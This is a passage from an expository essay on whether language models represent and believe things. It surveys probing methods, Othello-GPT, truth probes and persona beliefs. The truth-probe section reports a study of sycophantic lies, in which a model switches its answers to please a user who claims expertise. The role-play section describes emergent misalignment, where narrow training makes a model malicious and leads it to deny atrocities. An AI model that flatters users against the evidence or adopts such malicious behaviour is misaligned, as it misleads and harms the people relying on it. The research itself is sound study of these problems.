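Belinkov gives further reasons for caution. Probes can extract a good deal of information from networks whose weights are random. They can also memorise, as John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 by giving every word a random label and training probes to predict it. Other researchers trained networks on examples that all had the same value of some grammatical property, so the property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still learn to read it from those networks.

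### Information that a limited reader can use

An intercepted coded message carries a lot of information about the enemy's plans, but someone who can't break the code can't use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from this example in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They replace Shannon's observer, who has unlimited computing power, with a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

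For each reader in V, we take −log₂ of the probability it gives to the true answer and average over all cases. H_V(Y given X) is the lowest average that any reader in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without seeing X. The *usable information* is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given X).

If V contains every possible reader, this is ordinary mutual information.

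We can encode the heater controller's register, r, in two bits. Let b be the result of a fair coin toss, and let a equal r when b is 0 and the opposite of r when b is 1. Then r = 1 exactly when a and b differ. If we erase r, neither a nor b alone carries any information about the room, but together they determine r.

| What the reader sees | Mutual information with the room | Usable by a linear reader |
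|---|---|---|
| a | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| a and b | 0.86 bits | 0 bits |
| a, b, and a bit that is 1 when they differ | 0.86 bits | 0.86 bits |

The linear reader gets no usable information from a and b because no weighted sum of them is high when they differ and low when they match. If a later part of the machine compares the two and stores the result, the usable information rises from zero to 0.86 bits. This is consistent with the rule that processing can't add information because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, processing of this sort only makes existing information easier to use. So a network's layers can be useful even if they add no information about the input.

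The drawback is that the answer depends on the choice of readers. Barwise and Seligman faced a similar problem with the torch flashing SOS, which informs only people who know Morse code. Yetman defends simple probes by comparing them to a child on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, and likewise the later layers of a large network could probably read whatever a small probe can. But a small probe's failure doesn't show that the later layers would fail too.

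Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the effort a probe needs instead of limiting the probe in advance. They imagined that Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, counting the bits needed to describe the probe he will use to decode them. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a simple probe is enough and the message is short. A probe that has to memorise the labels takes many more bits to describe.

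They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, using real parts of speech and Hewitt and Liang's random labels:

| | Real parts of speech | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest layer: accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Lowest layer: message length | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| Next layer: accuracy | 97.5% | 91.9% |
| Next layer: message length | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |

In the lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on meaningless labels than on real grammatical ones. But the messages were shorter for the grammatical labels in both layers, as they should be.

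### Harding's three conditions

A network may not use information that is easy to read from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of an internal state: whether it carries information, whether that information is relevant to the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. They also note the familiar problem that if representing something only meant carrying information about it, a state could never misrepresent anything.

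Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, and a way to test each:

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about the property | A probe can predict the property on new inputs |
| The network uses this information for its task | Making the activations less informative about the property makes the output worse |
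| The activations can misrepresent the property | When they have it wrong, changing them to indicate the true value makes the output better |

The tests of use and error require researchers to *intervene* by stopping the network partway, changing some activations and running the later layers on the altered numbers. According to *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods* (2024), the network's behaviour should change if it uses the property, and should change little or not at all if it doesn't.

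Harding gives the example of a network that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, possibly because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, researchers would alter the network's activations until they indicated a noun, then check whether it rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical.

Changing one property represented in the activations without changing others is difficult. Nobody knows how the later layers use the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention must shift the predictions of every successful probe for the target property that resembles what the later layers could plausibly do. It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, or the output might change for an unrelated reason.

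Interventions have given mixed results. In one study that Belinkov describes, researchers used a probe to adjust how a network's activations encoded whether a subject was singular or plural, and the network then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In another, researchers repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and erased the information those probes used. The network's performance did not always drop much, even when the original probe had been very accurate.

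But a small drop doesn't prove the network wasn't using the information. According to Harding, more complicated probes could still read parts of speech after this sort of erasure. A network may also have a backup. Yetman compares this to a house set on fire by burning grease and lightning at the same time, where preventing one would not have saved it.

Harding's test of error makes some progress with the disjunction problem. When r = 1 in a warm room, correcting the register to "warm" turns the heater off, and when r = 0 in a cold room, correcting it to "cold" turns the heater on. Both changes are improvements. If r is instead about whether the room is cold or the sensor is wrong, then r = 1 is already correct in the warm room, because the sensor is wrong, and there is nothing to change. This reading doesn't explain why the warm room is heated, whereas "cold" explains both failures.

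But an output can only be better or worse relative to a task, and in Harding's framework the researcher specifies the task. Harding and Millikan both base the standard of correctness on what the state's user is supposed to achieve, but Millikan looked for this in the system's history.

### A network trained on Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on millions of records of games. The records listed only the moves, such as A4 or E6, with nothing about the board or the rules. As Yetman recounts, up to 99.99% of the moves the network proposed were legal. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, the researchers trained it again on data with a quarter of the possible games missing. On ordinary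 games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and only non-linear probes succeeded. This left some doubt about whether the network or the probes had computed the state of the board. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", and linear probes then worked. Linear probes had failed on colour for the same reason as in the example of the two registers. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is black, or if it belongs to the opponent and the player about to move is white, so no weighted sum of whose disc it is and which colour moves next gives the disc's colour.

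They also changed the activations so that a disc switched from "yours" to "mine", and the network's next moves suited the altered board. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) regards this as stronger evidence than probing alone that the network models the board, but says such interventions are much more difficult in realistic settings.

Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the network often computes its next move before it has finished computing the board. By then nearly every empty square is a legal move, so the network can choose a legal move without the full board. Activations that carry a full description of the board may therefore affect the choice of move early in a game but have little effect later.

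### Tracking a hidden process

In Othello the moves determine the board, so a good player never has to be uncertain about it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) studied a case where even the best possible observer would remain unsure.

The data come from a source with three hidden states. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then produces a letter, which matches the resulting state 85% of the time (A for state 1, B for state 2 and C for state 3). The setup resembles a heater controller reading a room whose temperature may change between readings, but with three conditions and a less accurate sensor.

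An observer who knows all this but sees only the letters can calculate the probability of each state by the same kind of update as the controller:

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 85% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 36% | 59% | 5% |

Each row is three numbers that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The points for every possible sequence of letters form a *fractal*, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted they would find this pattern inside a network trained on the letters.

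The network was a small transformer, the type of network that language models are based on. It had four layers and kept a running list of 64 numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each letter. It was trained only to predict the next letter and was never shown the hidden states. Shai and colleagues then fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities. The map reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

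A linear map with 64 inputs might produce almost any picture, so they checked for this. A map fitted to 20% of the cases worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the probabilities among the sequences, every point collapsed into the middle of the triangle. The pattern was also absent at the start of training and emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

Another experiment tested whether the activations carry more than the network needs for its next prediction. The source repeatedly produced two random bits followed by a third that was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. An observer who knows where each group of three begins can't use the first bit to predict the second, but must remember the first bit to predict the third.

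This process has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. If the network kept only that prediction, its activations would not distinguish those states. But the distances between its activations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched the distances between predictions (0.31). This pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all the layers, which makes sense because the last layer needs only the prediction for the next bit.

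By Harding's standards, these experiments establish that the activations carry information about the belief states, but not that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, and they acknowledged that they hadn't directly tested whether the network performs Bayesian updates. Accurate prediction doesn't require a linear encoding either. They cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the bits perfectly without encoding the belief states linearly. They also cite a finding that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, represent the same patterns after training.

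Their networks handled at most five hidden states and three symbols, while a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 pieces of text. For ordinary language, a complete belief state would need more dimensions than the residual stream has. A language model could therefore keep only a compressed version, and Shai and colleagues left open what it would discard.

Training also helps us choose between rival interpretations, which was a problem for the counting controller, because the training data give us a reason to choose one model and keep it even if the network later receives different data. If we fed this network letters from a source in which A usually went with state 2, its activations after an A would presumably still indicate, wrongly, an 85% probability of state 1.

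The choice is still not unique, because infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same stream of letters. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent the smallest of them. This narrows the choice, but if the real source were more complicated than necessary, the network's states would not match it exactly.

### Representations or a look-up table

Yetman argues that language models do represent things, and do not just retrieve memorised text. The argument uses conditions close to Harding's. Under these conditions, an internal state represents a thing if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state helps cause the behaviour.

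The Othello network made legal moves in games from the part of the game tree that was missing from its training data. A look-up table could not do this, because it returns only what someone has put into it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

Yetman's other example is a model trained on ordinary text. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave such a model 60 examples that paired the numerical codes for colours with their names, and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on this version, though it could hardly have memorised the new pairs.

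One reply is that the table might be approximate. A translation program without an entry for "kitty" could match it to "kitten" by their shared pairs of letters and give the same French word. Yetman answers that the program would then be comparing words with stored representations of their features, so this is one way of having representations. The answer is fair, but it lowers the standard for having them. If matching pairs of letters is enough, we learn little about how sophisticated a language model's representations are by showing that it has them.

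Yetman doesn't rely on behaviour alone. Suppose Maha is driving home by her usual route when she gets a call asking her to collect the children from school, and she later arrives with them. She may have had a map, or she may have tried every street, or turned right at every corner and been lucky. We would need to look inside to find out, which for language models means using probes and interventions. In 2024 researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that accompanied mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they fixed it at ten times its original strength, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations and described itself as the bridge. This shows that the pattern can affect what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence of what the pattern does at its normal strength.

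Yetman rejects Harding's condition about misrepresentation. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but still has a map. Whether a system succeeds depends on how it uses its representations as well as on whether they are accurate. That is a good reason not to blame every failure on a false representation, but a theory of content still has to explain what would make a representation false.

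Yetman also leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) takes up this question. Researchers have found, for example, that activations for the names of similar colours lie close together, and that activations for historical events line up in order of date. Williams warns that such correspondences are easy to find, since there is nearly always some way to match one structure to another. A correspondence with the world might also be a by-product of a correspondence with patterns in the text, in which case the correspondence with text would explain the model's success.

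In Williams's view, a correspondence with the world can give a state its content only if the model uses that correspondence in a way that explains its success at a task. Researchers would therefore have to show that some of a text-only model's tasks depend on representing the world accurately, since those tasks seem at first to be about text alone. If changing an event's date in the activations also changed the model's answers about what came first, that would show that the model uses the ordering, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the ordering is of events or of the words people use for them.

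## Whether language models have beliefs, since 2022

After a language model has processed "Paris is in France", its activations may carry the information that the sentence is true. Carrying information is not enough for belief, since tree rings carry information and nobody thinks that trees have beliefs. For the model to believe that Paris is in France, the state that carries the information must also function as a belief.

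Some critics see no point in looking for beliefs in language models. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, answered that this confuses what training rewards with how the model succeeds. Natural selection favors leaving descendants, yet people track the truth in some matters because it helps them survive and reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

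### Four standards

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model, and money might not motivate it. However, researchers can inspect and alter every activation in a model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed looking inside the model for a pattern that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four standards, which a pattern can meet to varying degrees.

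| Standard | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The pattern is mostly right about things the model should have learned | Check a probe on settled facts outside its training set |
| Coherence | Related sentences get verdicts that fit together | Negate, combine and reword sentences |
| Uniformity | The same way of decoding works for every subject | Train a probe on cities and test it on arithmetic |
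| Use | The model relies on the pattern to produce its output | Change "true" to "false" in the activations and see whether the answers get worse |

Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. This requirement resembles Dennett's demand that most of a believer's beliefs be true, but it applies only to subjects on which we would expect the model to be right.

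No single standard is enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy, using sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence, which doesn't require sentences labeled true or false. But "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true and easy to verify" are nearly as coherent as truth. They also coincide with truth on almost any list of settled facts, so the disjunction problem returns.

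It is harder to test whether a model uses an internal pattern as a belief than whether it uses one for grammar, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. A model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model which to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we alter its activations so that they represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, a model that uses the pattern should switch to the newspaper.

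*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a probe should not label claims true or false if the model could not have learned them. A probe that confidently labels such claims must be responding to something other than what the model has learned.

### How truth probes have done

Researchers usually score a truth probe by how often it rates a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe rates every false statement above every true one.

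In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) obtained probe scores of at least 0.96 on simple facts with an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama family. They then added typing errors, negated the statements, rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. In all four model families they tried, scores fell as the sentences became less like ordinary training text. Scores fell even with new probes trained on the altered sentences, so training only on the originals could not explain the fall. On a set of exam questions, scores fell even for those the model answered correctly. The probes used only the activations at the last piece of each statement, so the model may have kept the information elsewhere.

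Whether a truth probe works on negated statements depends partly on which layer it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at each of a model's 32 layers. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on these statements but scored close to 0 on negated ones. They had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together, which gives the wrong answer when the statement contains "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements also worked on negated ones. The truth of statements that required the model to count several cities or do arithmetic became readable only in later layers, and probes carried over to these statements less well. The models tested had at most 9 billion parameters.

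Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found consistent truth directions only in the more capable models they tested. In those models, probes trained on simple statements worked well on logical transformations of the statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) turned probe readings into probabilities to represent degrees of belief, and found that they seldom obeyed the laws of probability exactly but usually needed only modest adjustments to do so. People's degrees of belief aren't perfectly coherent either, so the finding is a reason to treat coherence as a matter of degree.

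Researchers have found it harder to show uniformity and use together. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction (for example, "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one of these domains worked well on the other four, but the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again after a user had claimed a doctorate and favoured a different answer. They counted the model's new answer as a lie if it had switched.

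A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, including sycophancy, so the model does have a general truth direction. But the model's switches may not all have been lies. If a mathematician tells you the answer to a mathematics question, you have some reason to change your mind, so a probe that does not flag the switch could sometimes be right.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether a smaller Llama model uses these directions, by shifting its activations along each one and measuring how strongly it then preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Most directions specific to one kind of truth strengthened the preference slightly, while the general direction weakened it. The model therefore seemed to use the specific directions rather than the general one, which best meets the standard of uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein allowed for something like this, writing that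 a model with many piecemeal ways of tracking truth would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

### Beliefs inferred from answers

On Dennett's view, a model with no single internal mark for truth could still be a believer, provided that ascribing beliefs to it predicts what it does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs from behaviour alone. Smolin and Wilder tried to do this with nine models in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). Their questions were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

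They gave each model 500 cases of each kind and put 16 separate prompts to it about every case. Three prompts asked how likely the answer was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to take a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses by one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z, with b greater than 0,

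so a stronger belief always makes the matching action more likely. They inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Allowing each case two hidden numbers instead of one brought no detectable improvement.

This test cannot be applied to the heater controller, which has only one action. McCarthy had expected rival ascriptions to disappear as behaviour became richer, and sixteen responses about each patient form a much longer message than one bit.

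Smolin and Wilder also presented the same decision in different ways. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 1/(r + 1), so at r = 2 the threshold is one third. In weaker models, the confidence threshold was often higher for a bet than for an equivalent decision worded differently. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, where a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined.

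This is good evidence that the models' answers are coherent, but it doesn't show whether they are connected to the world. A model that assigned each patient an arbitrary risk estimate and stuck to it would do just as well on the main test. Brafman and Tennenholtz's method had the same limitation.

### Chalmers's thought log

We can predict little of what a machine will do from its beliefs unless we also know its goals. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions *propositional attitudes* because each is an attitude to a proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers set researchers the aim of *thought logging*, or recording a system's most important propositional attitudes as they change. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal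 of making that move, and then the move.

A list of active concepts would not be enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A list of propositions would not be enough either, because it matters whether the system believes that a war has begun or wants one to begin.

Chalmers took the general method from *radical interpretation*, a problem that Donald Davidson and David Lewis posed in the 1970s. Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the stranger. For a neural network, Chalmers would start from its structure, weights, activations and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. The interpreter has to solve for beliefs and goals together, because a system tends to do what would achieve its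 goals if its beliefs were true.

According to Chalmers, most theories of content rely on information (what a state correlates with), use (what the state goes on to cause), or both. Theories based on information work well for perception but poorly for concepts such as addition or democracy. Theories based on use handle those concepts better but often leave several interpretations open. For example, they leave open the reversed reading of the heater controller, which fits what r = 1 causes but not what it correlates with.

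Chalmers compared four existing methods with his aim:

| Method | What it can find | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | The activations that matter most to one fact | It covers one fact at a time, and the results are fragile |
| Probes | Whether a chosen proposition is marked as true | Researchers need the right answers for training, and goals are out of reach |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which of millions of features are active | Most features are concepts, not whole propositions |
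| Chain of thought | Sentences in which the model reasons towards an answer | The sentences may omit or misstate what led to the answer |

In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and restore them layer by layer until the model again answers "Paris". They can then edit the layer that does most to restore the answer, so that the model says the tower is in Rome and advises visitors to fly there. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit has not given it a robust belief.

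A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-encodes activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers used one with 34 million features to find the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet. A log of such features would still not show how they combine. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues began to address this by training one probe for names, another for countries and a third for which name goes with which country. Together the probes can produce "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for that sentence, but they can produce only the kinds of sentence the researchers have planned for.

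Chalmers tried to avoid disputes about whether machines have minds by defining *generalized* propositional attitudes, which even a thermostat has. This definition makes thought logging a practical project, but even a perfect log would not show whether the model has beliefs of the kind people have.

### Whether text connects a model to things

Even a complete log has to include what the model's states are about, and many language models have learned only from text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the word with one.

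One reply is that the octopus has indirect contact with coconuts. Its states correlate with the word "coconut", and people often use the word when coconuts are present. Williams doubts that this is enough, because people also write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary. By Dretske's standard, one unreliable link of this kind prevents the states from carrying information about coconuts. A probabilistic theory allows for unreliable links, but if coconuts affect the model only through text, its states can't carry more information about coconuts than the text does. So the amount of information gives no reason to say that the states are about the fruit rather than the word.

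Another reply appeals to *deference*. People today can refer to Aristotle because they use his name as others do, in a tradition that goes back to people who met him. Philosophers including Matthew Mandelkern and Herman Cappelen have argued that a language model might refer in the same way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models' outputs have no meaning because the models lack the intentions that meaning requires. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she calls a five-year-old "quite tall", she intends a comparison with other five-year-olds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to words in general. Any string of letters could belong to endlessly many languages, so a speaker's intention must also determine which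 conventions apply. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but only footwear in Canada.

They accept that deference sometimes replaces a speaker's own intention. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it was, her words mean whatever the first speaker meant. But they think such cases are rare. A model also has no single first speaker to defer to, because it learned from people who wrote about both kinds of bat.

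The weaker premise is that models lack the relevant intentions. If a model writes that a bat is stuck in the window, then recommends turning off the lights and calling a wildlife rescue, something in its activations must favour the animal sense of "bat" over the sporting one. This may not be an intention, but ruling that out requires a theory of what such states represent, which is the matter in dispute. The argument also concerns what the model's words mean, not what it believes, and an animal can have beliefs without having any words.

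Training might give a language model's internal states content that correlation alone can't. Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies a theory that the philosopher Nicholas Shea published in 2018. Shea agrees with Millikan that a state's content depends on its function, but allows functions to come from learning and design as well as from evolution. Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but some could acquire it if he learned from feedback until they reliably guided successful behaviour. On such a theory, a language model's internal states can have content because training preserved the ones that helped it succeed.

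Language models are first trained to predict the next piece of text, which suggests that the function of their internal states is to track text. Similarly, when the landlord kept only the controllers that protected the pipes, their registers were about pipes rather than comfort. But this is not decisive, since a state may help predict reports of battles precisely because it corresponds to the order of the battles. Developers also usually train models further with rewards that favour true answers, if imperfectly.

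Landau and Keren use the theory against the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh's team had found that as models grow, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, even when one model handles text and another handles pictures. The team attributed this to the models all approximating the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that two models can agree about similarities without anything determining what their states represent or when they are wrong. They also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that larger models produce more agreement by chance. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported effects disappeared and only more local agreement remained.

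Williams takes the middle position that a match between a model's internal structure and the world counts if the model exploits it. His clearest example is the *place cells* in a rat's brain. Each is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several theories of route planning, a rat can run through these connections without moving to find the shortest way to a goal. Its success then depends on the match between the cells and the places.

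Some models now take in images as well as text. The bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both the name of the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. This makes it harder to say that the pattern is only about words, though a picture is still an intermediate step between the bridge and the model.

### Whose belief a probe reads

Language models learn from text by millions of authors who disagree, and can write in the voice of any of them. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which the first stage of training gives a model a range of characters, or *personas*, and later training selects and refines one called the Assistant. When a probe finds that a model marks a sentence as true, the belief might therefore belong to the Assistant, to another character, or to the network that produces them all.

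In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this by having a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play 15 historical characters with outdated beliefs. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1, then measured how far the scores for the character's false beliefs moved towards 1. They also challenged the model after it asserted a false claim, and asked it questions whose answers depended on the claim.

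They compared three kinds of further training. One used 300 answers in the character's voice. Another, Open Character Training, also trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. The third produced *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The false claims for that model included denials of historical atrocities.

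| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on answers written in a character's voice, the model gave that character's identity 98% of the time when asked who it was. But when challenged, it usually withdrew the character's false beliefs, often while still speaking in character, as if it were playing a role.

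This counts against the view that the believer is whichever character is speaking. The best reason for taking characters seriously, given by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), is that characters have stable and broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, while the same model can behave quite differently across conversations. A defender of this view could reply that Darwin was only a role, and that the Assistant, or a character produced by deeper training, is more than that. The lower rows of the table give this reply some support. They also show that the two kinds of evidence can conflict, since Open Character Training made the model defend its claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did but moved the probe less than half as far.

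If the network itself is the believer, that would explain why the probe's output hardly changed when the model played Darwin. The network's knowledge of physics is in its weights, and playing a character needn't change it. Chalmers similarly distinguishes lasting beliefs, which a network would store in its weights, from passing judgements, which would be in its activations.

One network can reach different judgements at the same time. Smolin and Wilder had two models begin reasoning about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each beginning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had started. The same network can therefore give conflicting answers in two conversations about whether a patient is ill, and it would be odd to attribute both opinions to its weights. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is sometimes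 useful to distinguish the network's beliefs from those of an *instance*, meaning the network together with the text of one conversation. Answers from one line of reasoning still usually helped to predict answers from another, so the instances had a good deal in common.

The remaining option is that neither the model nor any character it plays has beliefs. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues argued that we should understand a conversational model as playing roles, which lets us talk about what a character believes without ascribing beliefs to the system behind it. On this view, even a steady probe reading needn't be anyone's belief. Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes partly detect what people widely accept, and a model could represent this simply because it helps predict what people write.

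The probe scores are somewhat related to the model's behavior. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the models trained to answer in character defended about 7% of the false claims with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores. The correlation is weak, but a probe that detected only how common a claim is in print would not obviously predict which claims a model defends.
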